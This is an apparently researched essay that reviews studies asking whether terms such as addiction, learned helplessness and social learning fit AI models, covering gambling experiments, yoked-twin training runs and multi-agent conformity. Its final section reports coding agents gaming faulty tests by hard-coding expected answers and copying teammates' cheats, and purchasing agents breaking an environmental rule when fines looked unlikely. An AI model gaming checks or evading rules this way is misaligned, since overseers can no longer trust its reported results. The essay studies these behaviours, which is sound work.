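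Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, object that half of the slot-machine prompts hinted at hidden patterns. The hint describes the belief under study, and the reasoning scored as "illusion of control" was most prominent in those games. This weakens the evidence from the models' reasoning more than the evidence from their bets. The second experiment had no such hint. On the slot machine, four models with variable betting still went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with none of the five additions, compared with 59% with all five.

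There are other reasons to be cautious about the models' written reasoning. The prompts could include a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses", so a model's remark about a cold streak may partly repeat the prompt. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's stated emotions and risk scores at simulated slot machines did not reliably predict its bets. A model that writes about recovering its losses may therefore be betting for some other reason.

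Lee and colleagues also told models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best. This cut the gap between variable and fixed betting from 20 points to 2 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 14 to about zero for Gemma-2-9B, and from 76 to 40 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. Because a short explanation almost eliminated the gap for Gemini and Gemma, "compulsive" describes their betting poorly, although it fits LLaMA's somewhat better.

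In another control, the prompt included an example of a player who raised their stakes. The example clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, so copying an example in the prompt explains little of the behaviour. This control can't rule out the influence of gamblers described in the training text.

### Inside two of the models

Lee and colleagues could examine the internal activity of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B because their weights are public. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, and tried to predict each model's betting from those features. After they removed the effects of balance and round number, the features explained 17% of the variation in Gemma's betting aggression on the slot machine and 11% of the variation in LLaMA's. For loss chasing, the features explained 6% for Gemma and 11%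 for LLaMA. Lee and colleagues call these weak monitoring signals.

They then tried steering, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activity as it runs. They made the pattern by comparing the model's activity in rounds where it bet boldly for its situation with its activity in rounds where it bet cautiously. Adding this pattern raised both models' stakes more than adding random patterns of the same size. Removing it lowered Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. A pattern based on the sparse features had no clear effect on the stakes, even though those features helped predict the stakes.

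The steering results are causal evidence that a model's internal activity affects how much it bets. But that would also be true of a model that bets sensibly, so the results don't support the process claim that models gamble for the same reasons as people with an addiction. ReadWrite's *Study finds AI models mimic human gambling* quotes a stronger claim from a release for an earlier version of the study, that models "internalize human-like cognitive biases" beyond mimicking their training data. That claim is absent from the revised paper, which describes the evidence from predicting bets as correlational.

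### Losses and newer models

All six models were small or dated by late 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun of the slot-machine experiment on the strongest current models. The nearest test is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a bankroll to bet on a past season of English football. Five models played the season five times each, and all of them lost money on average. Six of the 25 runs ended in ruin, but none of those were by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Two runs did the opposite of chasing losses. One Opus run reduced its stakes after a series of losses, and one GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after finding that it had no advantage over the bookmakers.

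Agents had to place at least one bet on every matchday, so their continued betting is not evidence of persistence. In one run, repeated tool-call errors led the model Kimi K2.5 to accidentally stake 98% of its remaining money on a single match. The slot-machine study's formula would still count this as extreme betting.

Researchers have also tested whether models put more money into failing projects, as people often do. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the division it had previously funded did badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million on average. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when someone else had made the earlier choice, whereas people typically invest more in their own failed choices. But the model gave a failing division 69% of the money on average when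 another prompt cast it as an executive who had championed that division for over twenty years and whose job, stock options and child's tuition were at stake.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that past investment had essentially no effect on the decisions of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, under any condition. The corresponding effect in people is about 35 percentage points. This sunk-cost effect is therefore not a general trait of language models, though some prompts can produce it.

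### What the clinical word adds

Gambling addiction in people has symptoms and effects similar to those of substance use disorder, according to Mass General Brigham's *Gambling Addiction*. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), which Lee and colleagues cite, lists nine signs of what it calls gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four within a year, along with significant distress or impairment. The signs include preoccupation with gambling, irritability when trying to cut down, repeated failed attempts to stop, lying about gambling, and risking a job or relationship, none of which the slot-machine study measures.

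Even the behaviours the study measures overlap little with those on the manual's list. The list omits raising one's own target, and although it includes chasing losses, it describes a person who returns another day to win the money back, whereas the study measures the next bet in the same game. Each game started afresh, so a model had no losses from an earlier game to win back. Schulz and Scheuber, in their audit of psychiatric terms applied to machines, adopt a definition on which a disorder must also harm whoever has it, and a model playing with simulated money has no savings or job to lose.

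Playing a game with unfavourable odds isn't in itself a sign of disorder, since many people who gamble in casinos don't have one. Economists often explain their behaviour with prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and give too much weight to small chances of a large win. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (2026) uses a version of this theory to work out when a gambler facing such odds would stop, and it doesn't mention illness.

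The clinical literature helped Lee and colleagues decide what to measure, and their finding is useful to a developer deciding whether an agent should set its own stakes. But calling the behaviour "addiction-like" adds little to saying that an agent that can choose its stake each round keeps betting and, after a loss, stakes a larger share of what it has left. The term mostly adds implications that nobody has tested, and the "-like" is easily dropped. Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior* called the addiction "real", although the original descriptor excludes craving.

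A test closer to the manual's criteria would give an agent useful work, a memory file and access to a slot machine over many sessions. Researchers could record how often it returned to the machine in a later session after losing, whether it neglected its work to play, and whether it broke betting limits it had set for itself.

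## Can a language model acquire learned helplessness?

"Learned helplessness", like "addiction", has clinical associations, because psychologists have used it to explain depression. But it was originally the name for a result in an animal experiment, so researchers can repeat the experiment with a language model instead of only borrowing the term.

### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania discovered learned helplessness by accident. They had exposed dogs to tones paired with electric shocks. When they later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier would end a shock, most of the dogs never learned to jump. Leaving out the tones made no difference.

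Martin Seligman and Steven Maier suspected that the dogs failed because nothing they did had affected the earlier shocks. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes how they tested this in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel. They yoked each dog in the second group to one in the first, so that its shocks started and stopped at the same moments, but pressing its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, all 24 dogs went into the box with the barrier. The dogs that had been able to end their shocks learned to jump as readily as those that had received none, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

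A typical yoked dog ran around for about 30 seconds, then lay down and whined until the shock ended. It was physically able to jump. When the experimenters opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump the barrier to leave.

Maier and Seligman defined control using two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if some action changes how likely the outcome is:

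p(outcome | action) ≠ p(outcome | no action)

Suppose a shock ends within a second half the time when a dog presses the panel, and a fifth of the time when it doesn't. The dog then has some control over the shock. If the shock is equally likely to end whether or not the dog does something, and this is true of everything the dog can do, then the dog has no control, even if the shock sometimes happens to stop just as the dog presses the panel.

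In their original account, the yoked dogs had learned that the two probabilities were equal and expected the same in the new box, which gave them less reason to try and made success harder to recognise. For example, about a third of the dogs with earlier inescapable shocks jumped the barrier once and then went back to enduring the shock, whereas an untreated dog learned quickly after one escape. So the name "learned helplessness" combined a pattern claim, that animals fail to escape after shocks they couldn't control, with a process claim about what they had learned.

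### How a brain experiment separated two accounts

The original account had trouble explaining why the effect usually wore off within two or three days. Maier and Seligman revised that account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They proposed that passivity is an animal's default, unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that the animal instead learns that it has control, which suppresses the passivity.

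Both accounts predict that yoked animals will be passive and that animals with control won't be, so repeating the experiment could not decide between them. Schulz and Scheuber explain why intervening in the brain could. If helplessness is learned, a rat that can end its shocks doesn't learn it and needs no protection, so silencing a brain region that protects against passivity should make no difference to that rat. If passivity is the default, silencing the region should make the rat passive.

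In 2005, Amat and colleagues used a drug to briefly silence part of the prefrontal cortex in rats. Some of the rats could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel, and their yoked partners could not. With the region silenced, the rats that had control learned to turn the wheel as quickly as other rats, but in a later escape task they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, report that silencing had removed the benefit of control, while yoked rats did just as badly whether or not the region was silenced. In the reverse experiment, the researchers activated the region while rats received shocks they could not end, and these rats later escaped well.

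Baratta and colleagues trace the passivity to cells in the brainstem that release serotonin. Prolonged shock activates these cells strongly and leaves them oversensitive for a few days, which matches how long the passivity lasts. When an animal can control the shock, the prefrontal cortex inhibits these cells.

Most of this work used male rats. Control did not protect females, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They seemed to rely more on the brain's habit system, which links a situation to an action without tracking whether the action makes a difference. When the researchers shifted females towards the system that tracks the effects of actions, control protected them too. Two rats can therefore have equal control over a shock and be equally good at ending it, yet be affected differently by it.

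*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* criticises the revised account, arguing that there isn't enough evidence to deny that helplessness can be learned. Evidence that rats learn about control doesn't by itself show that they learn nothing when they lack it.

### Twins with the same rewards

In the 1960s, the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that the yoked design also has a weakness, because the two animals in a pair are different individuals. Suppose half of all dogs are sensitive and half are hardy. Sensitive dogs end a shock after 2 seconds and hardy ones after 10. Shocks longer than 5 seconds have lasting effects, but only on sensitive dogs. No dog with control would then suffer lasting effects, but a quarter of the yoked dogs would, because they would be sensitive dogs with hardy partners. Control has no effect in this example, and testing more pairs would only measure the 25% more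 precisely.

Maier and Seligman replied in 1976 that Church's argument did not apply to them because their yoked animals were the experimental group, not the control group, but relabelling the groups doesn't remove the bias. The brain experiment is a better reply, since the rats with the silenced brain region still controlled when their shocks ended and became passive anyway.

Two copies of a language model start out identical, so the problem doesn't arise. Marc-André Schulz used such copies in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, where "plasticity" means the speed at which a model learns from further training. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz asked whether the first copy would later learn a new task faster.

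The copies came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with public weights. They played a text game in which the model answers A or B on each of two turns and may then receive a reward. Before the experiment, Schulz had trained the model to follow a rule in this game, answering B and then A. Each copy then trained for 64 weight updates, playing eight games per update.

The copy with control received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The yoked copy received the same reward as its twin in each game. Each copy also lost 0.2 whenever it began with B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. The table shows the average net reward for each choice, assuming that the yoked copy's twin always answers B and then A.

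| Answers | Copy with control | Yoked copy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B, then B | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, then either | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 games and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies answered A twice in a game 2,369 times, compared with 23 times for the copies with control. If answering B is like pressing the panel, this resembles the way the yoked dogs pressed less, but it has an ordinary explanation. Beginning with B reduced a yoked copy's reward by 0.2 and earned it nothing extra. Schulz trained the copies with a version of REINFORCE, so if every answer had earned the same reward, training would not have systematically favoured A in the yoked copies.

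### What was reset, and what the copies learned next

Schulz wanted the weights to be the only thing that carried a copy's history into the next stage. Schulz therefore cleared the prompt, so that no copy could read a record of its earlier games. Schulz also reset the optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the weights, because it keeps running averages that affect later updates. Certain weights were also put on a common scale, since rescaling them can change how fast a network trains without changing its answers.

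Each copy then learned a similar game with new answer symbols, X and Y. It had to learn each of the four possible sequences in a separate run of 32 updates. Schulz measured a copy's gain as its average performance after training began minus its performance beforehand, so starting at a higher level didn't count as gain. One point is a hundredth of a unit of expected reward, after costs.

The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their yoked twins, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.76 to 5.16. The copy with control gained more in all eight pairs. If control had no effect and either twin were equally likely to gain more, the chance that all eight pairs would differ in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%. The result also held for eight other starting versions of the model (3.02 points) and for four versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times the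 size (3.90 points).

The advantage was largest when the new game rewarded the same rule as the old one, where practice could easily explain it. But the copies with control also learned the sequences XX and YY faster, although they began slightly behind on both. After four updates, their probability of giving the right sequence was about 10 and 12 percentage points higher. By 16 updates, both groups had nearly the maximum score, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they eventually did.

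Schulz could predict this advantage from the weights before the new training began. For small changes, a network's answers respond almost linearly to its weights, and a table called the Jacobian records how much each answer would move if each weight changed slightly. Schulz combined each copy's Jacobian with its starting answers to simulate the training. The simulation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points across the four sequences, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz swapped the twins' Jacobians but kept their starting answers the same, the predicted advantage reversed. The copies with control therefore seem to have learned faster because each training step moved their answers more effectively, a difference that their answers before the test would not have revealed.

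### Help from control or harm from its absence?

A difference between twins could mean that having control helped one copy or that lacking it harmed the other. To tell which, Schulz added reference copies that were not trained on rewards from the game. They received only the training updates that all copies shared, which came from a second game whose answer the model already knew. The table compares these results with the 1967 experiment on dogs.

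| | With control, compared with untreated | Without control, compared with untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs escaping shock | About the same | Much worse |
| Model copies learning a new game | 3.81 points better | 0.56 points better |

The interval for the yoked copies ran from −0.22 to 1.50 points, so they may have been no different from the reference copies, and any harm was probably small. The yoked copies had also learned to avoid the penalty for beginning with B, which might have helped them later and hidden some harm caused by the uninformative rewards. Still, most of the gap came from a benefit to the copies with control.

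The benefit might have come from practice rather than control, because the copies with control, unlike their twins, had spent nearly all their games practising one sequence. To test this, Schulz trained further copies to reproduce the answers of the copies with control, in the same order but without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Practice alone could account for most of the benefit in this experiment.

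Animal researchers had met the same difficulty in the 1970s. Engberg and colleagues gave one group of pigeons food for pressing a treadle and another group free food. When the birds were later trained to peck a key, those that had worked for food learned fastest and those given free food learned slowest. The researchers called this learned industriousness and learned laziness. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974) ran related experiments in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking* and concluded that the earlier training had left the birds with actions that competed with pecking. A bird that has learned to wait by the food tray will be slow to peck a key elsewhere, even if it isn't lazy.

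### Identical answers, different rewards

Schulz's second experiment removed the difference in what the twins practised. Sixteen pairs trained on answers that Schulz had written in advance, so both twins received the same answers in the same order. In every update, two of the eight games contained the sequence B, A. Exactly two games received a reward, and no answer carried a penalty. One twin's rewards always went to the two B, A games, while the other's went to two games chosen without regard to the answers.

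The training rule compares each game's reward with the average of the other seven. A rewarded game therefore scores 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded one 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In the copy with control, B, A scores 6/7 every time, so every update makes it more likely. In the other copy, any game has a 2 in 8 chance of a reward, and its average score is

2/8 × 6/7 − 6/8 × 2/7 = 0

Individual updates still change this copy's weights, but the rewards don't push its answers consistently in any direction.

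The new task differed more from the old one than in the first experiment. It had three answer options, three turns and a different format, and the copies learned it from correct examples instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the probability of a fully correct sequence rose 8.67 percentage points more (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45) in the copies whose rewards had followed their answers than in the copies they were paired with. The difference had the same direction in all 16 pairs. Its size can't be compared directly with the effect in the first experiment, because the task, the measure and the period of learning were all different.

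This is strong evidence that the link between answers and rewards affected later learning, because the twins had practised the same answers and received the same number of rewards. It's less clear why the link matters. Schulz leaves open whether a model needs rewards that depend on its answers, or only training that keeps pushing its answers in one direction. The copies that imitated without rewards give some support to the second, simpler explanation, since they had consistent training and did nearly as well as the copies with control.

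The second experiment also compared only the twins with each other. Only the first experiment therefore supports the conclusion that having control helps more than lacking it harms. A set of reference copies could show whether random rewards do more damage when the answers are fixed.

### What transferred from the animal experiments

The yoked design transferred well, and the machine version is better in several ways. The twins start out identical, which removes Church's bias. An experimenter can make both perform the same actions, which is impossible with two dogs, and can inspect their weights before the test. Schulz could also separate the effects of reward and practice by training extra copies on a recorded history.

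The word "helplessness" fits the result poorly. A helpless dog fails at something an untreated dog can do, whereas the yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies and reached the same final score as their twins. Schulz describes the finding mainly as a benefit of control and uses learned helplessness as a theory to test. The result agrees with the revised account in that the difference came from what the subjects with control had learned. But that account explains how control protects an animal from the effects of shock. The copies received no shocks and have no stress response to suppress, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the same process operates in dogs and models. It also didn't test whether a model feels anything.

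Schulz considers it an open question whether animals also benefit from control, compared with untreated animals. The pigeon experiments suggest that they might, since birds that had worked for food learned faster than birds with almost no earlier training, though competing actions make this hard to interpret. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* also reviews evidence from young primates. Those that had control over rewards later coped more actively with stress than those that received rewards regardless of what they did. The second term in the title of another review, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, is closer to Schulz's result, but even that may imply too much. Neither twin chose its answers in the second experiment, and the results don't show that a copy represented itself as having control.

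The finding is also limited because Schulz tested only two small models, trained only some of their weights, and used button games with a rule the models already knew. Schulz also didn't run a copy that only read a description of its history, so Schulz and Scheuber rate the result as untested against explanations based on the model's training text. If the effect holds for large models, a grader that gives partly random scores might slow a model's later learning as well as its current learning, and developers might not detect this with ordinary tests of the model's answers.

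We can learn little from the experiment about a deployed agent that gives up after a series of failures, because those failures can affect it only through its context. Their effect can also be the opposite of passivity. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after reading that it had failed. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) applies the term "learned helplessness" more loosely, as a metaphor, to models that refuse certain requests.

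A closer test of helplessness would use an agent that can try to fix errors in its work. During training, one copy would be able to remove the errors by repairing them. A second, yoked copy would see the same errors appear and disappear at the same moments as the first, whatever it tried, and a third copy would have no such training. All three would then face a new set of errors that they could fix. If the yoked copy made fewer attempts than the untrained one, it would show the pattern seen in the dogs. The experimenter would also need to repeat the training with no penalty for attempting a repair, because otherwise the agent might only have learned to avoid being penalised for useless attempts.

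## Do agents copy one another's conduct, and is that social learning?

An agent in a team reads the record of its own actions, and also what other agents did and how it turned out. If one agent finds a way to cheat, others may soon cheat too, and researchers describe this with words such as "contagion", "norm" and "peer pressure". "Agents cheat more often after seeing a teammate cheat" is a pattern claim. Calling this "social learning" is a process claim, because it implies that agents acquire the practice by observing others, as people do.

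### Four ways for agents to become alike

Suppose a coding agent opens a shared file and sees that a teammate got past a faulty test by hard-coding the expected answer. The agent then does the same. At least four processes could explain this.

The agent may be imitating an example. Language models readily reuse a solution that appears in their context, even without being rewarded for it. Similarly, an agent's own earlier mistakes can lead to more mistakes.

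The agent may instead be responding to the teammate's reward, an effect the psychologist Albert Bandura called vicarious reinforcement. In his 1965 experiment, described in a Macmillan textbook, children watched a film in which an adult behaved aggressively and was then rewarded, punished or neither, depending on the version. Children who saw the adult punished imitated the behaviour much less than the others. But when the experimenter offered snacks and stickers for showing what the adult had done, nearly all the children in every group could do it. Bandura therefore held, as UTEP's *Albert Bandura* explains, that reward affects whether people perform a behaviour they have observed, not whether they learn it. Vicarious reinforcement stretches the usual definition of reinforcement, because the consequence follows someone else's action. Some behaviour analysts prefer to treat the observed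 reward as a signal of which behaviour is likely to be rewarded.

The agent may also infer that the practice is permitted. It could infer this from a teammate's success, but also from a line in the instructions alone. Or the agents may be copies of one model that find the same shortcut without reading one another's work.

| Process | Cheat accepted | No outcome shown | Cheat rejected | Further prediction |
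|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an example | Copied | Copied as often | Copied as often | Agents also copy their own earlier cheats |
| Vicarious reinforcement | Copied most | Copied less, or as often | Rarely copied | The agent must see someone rewarded |
| Inferred permission | Copied most | Sometimes copied | Copied less | A statement of permission works without an example |
| Shared origin | No effect | No effect | No effect | Agents cheat as often with an empty record |

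### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's conduct, using six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid used programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

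When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, they could open a record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

However, 33% of the team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Later experiments varied this sentence, the example and the label separately. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

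| What the agent's context contained | Cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record and no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| The sentence about acceptance, but no teammates | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
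| An accepted cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% to 100% |

An example with no stated outcome raised cheating from 6% to 64%, which strongly supports imitation. The sentence about acceptance raised it to 44% without any example or teammate, so neither imitation nor vicarious reinforcement can explain that rise. Inferred permission can explain it, although agents also learned from the sentence what would count as success. Shared origin helps to explain why many agents independently found the same kind of cheat, but it can't explain the differences between the rows, because they all used the same model.

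Vaid concludes both that the label strongly affects copying and that rejection offers little protection. These conclusions are compatible because the first rests on the change in odds and the second on the share of agents that still cheated. The audit note lowered the cheating rate from 96% (odds of 24 to 1) to 68% (odds of about 2 to 1). This cut the odds to roughly an eleventh, but about two-thirds of the agents still cheated.

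The audit note also recorded that the teammate had been penalised. A simple vicarious-reinforcement account predicts that few agents would copy the cheat, just as few children copied the punished adult. The high rate of copying is evidence against that account, but weaker evidence against Bandura's full theory, in which people can learn a method from someone who is punished and use it when they have a reason to. Vaid's agents had such a reason, because no honest program could pass all the tests.

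Further evidence for inferred permission is mixed. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. Including a note with an admission that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also trained a probe on the open model Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where such a statement scored 1 and working alone scored 0, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference is weak evidence.

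The effect seems to depend on what stays in the context. Agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

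Models also differ greatly in how they respond to another agent's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse order between companies: an earlier Claude model often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Models copied a configuration file that looked like ordinary testing equipment more readily than a bare command that ended the test early. The claim that agents copy cheats is therefore too broad unless it specifies the model and the kind of cheat.

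### When somebody else pays the fine

An agent that reads a teammate's code may learn a method as well as an outcome. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied a violation that agents could commit without learning a method. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others.

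When the prompt described a small fine and an unlikely audit, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. Adding that a similar company had been fined raised these rates to 92% and 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect and significantly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models.

The response to news of a similar company's fine resembles vicarious punishment, but the news is also evidence that the authorities enforce the rule. Information about enforcement can raise compliance even when no peer is involved. When the prompt stated the regulation as a firm requirement, Gemini complied 34% of the time with a small, unlikely fine and 100% of the time with a large, likely one. To isolate the peer's effect, researchers could compare "a similar company was fined" with an equally informative statement about how often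 fines occur. If both raised compliance equally, the peer's punishment would have no effect beyond the information it gives about risk.

### How a cheat spreads through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

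In human networks, such a gap may arise because similar people associate with one another. That is less of a concern here, since the agents ran on one model and worked on the same problem. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so their conduct depended on the problem as well as on their neighbours.

Exposure to other agents' conduct is harder to interpret outside an experiment. In one incident, agents appear to have influenced one another through a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

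Hu and colleagues analysed when cheating grows as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats, and each new agent reads k submissions. It then sees one cheat with a probability of about kx. If it adopts that cheat with probability θ, and otherwise produces a passing program with probability u, the next share of cheats is about

kθx / u

Cheating therefore grows when kθ/u is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.04, this ratio is 0.4 if agents usually pass half the tasks, so cheating dies out. If they pass only a tenth, the ratio is 2, and cheating spreads at first. This fits the finding that cheats persisted mainly on hard tasks, where there were few honest solutions to dilute them.

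### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also develop a shared practice without copying a rule-breaker. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's context contained only its last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a larger group. Every population still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

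When a Llama 3.1 agent could choose only between the letters Q and M, it kept its letter 99.4% of the time after matching its partner in the first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. This looks like reinforcement by the agent's own results, but its prompt also included an instruction to maximise its points. With only two letters, switching after a mismatch is the same as copying the partner, so this test cannot distinguish imitation from a response to failure.

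Shared origin explains some of the conventions, but not all. When the whole alphabet was available, populations settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. Agents with no history chose M and Q about equally often, yet the populations favoured M. This bias came from how agents responded to similar histories, so tests of single agents without a history would have missed it. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

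To test how stable a convention was, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. In Llama 3.1, one convention collapsed without any such agents.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a related process with a curve that links an agent's choice to the choices it sees. A simple curve of this type is

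P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

where m is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the model's own leaning. Suppose 60% choose A, so m is 0.2, and the model has no leaning. If β is 2, the share choosing A rises to 69%, 82% and then 93% as everyone updates together. If β is 0.5, it falls to 55% and continues towards half. Two models can therefore both follow majorities, but only one of them produces a lasting convention.

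### Agents on a public platform

In January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents. Agents there seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, but people could direct an agent's posts, and a security flaw let them post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure this human influence from the timing of posts. Many agents ran on a program that woke them at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Fairly regular gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while irregular gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours give 1.2.

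Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts also produced 32% of all comments, so a few operators may account for much of the apparent agreement.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human prompting, because an agent might post irregularly without it. Li's main check used a shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters returned first, which shows that their owners were attentive, but not that the owners directed the posts.

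Other studies of Moltbook disagree about social learning. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted little to feedback or to one another. It also treated the site as having no human involvement, which Li's results make doubtful. *Form Without Function* (2026) identified two influences other than social learning. Posting volume and upvoting changed overnight when the platform changed its instructions, while a flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, which suggests that agents share these traits because of their underlying models. Without control over who reads what, such field data cannot establish that agents learned from one another.

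### What the social words add

The term "peer pressure" implies that a model is influenced by the presence of other speakers. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this on six small open models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. After a model answered a question correctly, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. Models abandoned their correct answer in 66.5% of cases when the lines named no speaker, 57.4% when they came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79.4% when they came from a panel of experts. When models were only asked to check their answer, they abandoned it in 10.3% of cases. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated answer, and a bare mention of people did not increase it.

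The best evidence for a social effect comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026). Models voted on questions with no right answer, such as whether to display apples or bananas in a room. Four of six models followed the others more often when the prompt described the vote as public, and five did so when it added that the vote would affect their evaluation. The others' opinions stayed the same, so repetition can't explain the increase. But *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes that models in such experiments face no actual social consequences, and interprets deference as a learned rule of thumb. The result supports a claim about behaviour, that descriptions of social consequences affect votes, but doesn't show that a model wants approval or fears rejection.

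"Norm" suits the shared letter in the naming game, where it describes the group, but it can mislead as an explanation of why an individual agent cheats. If agents follow what teammates do, seeing honest teammates should reduce cheating. But when Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents shown an empty record. A plain description of the context, in which honest work fails and only passing code counts, predicts this result better.

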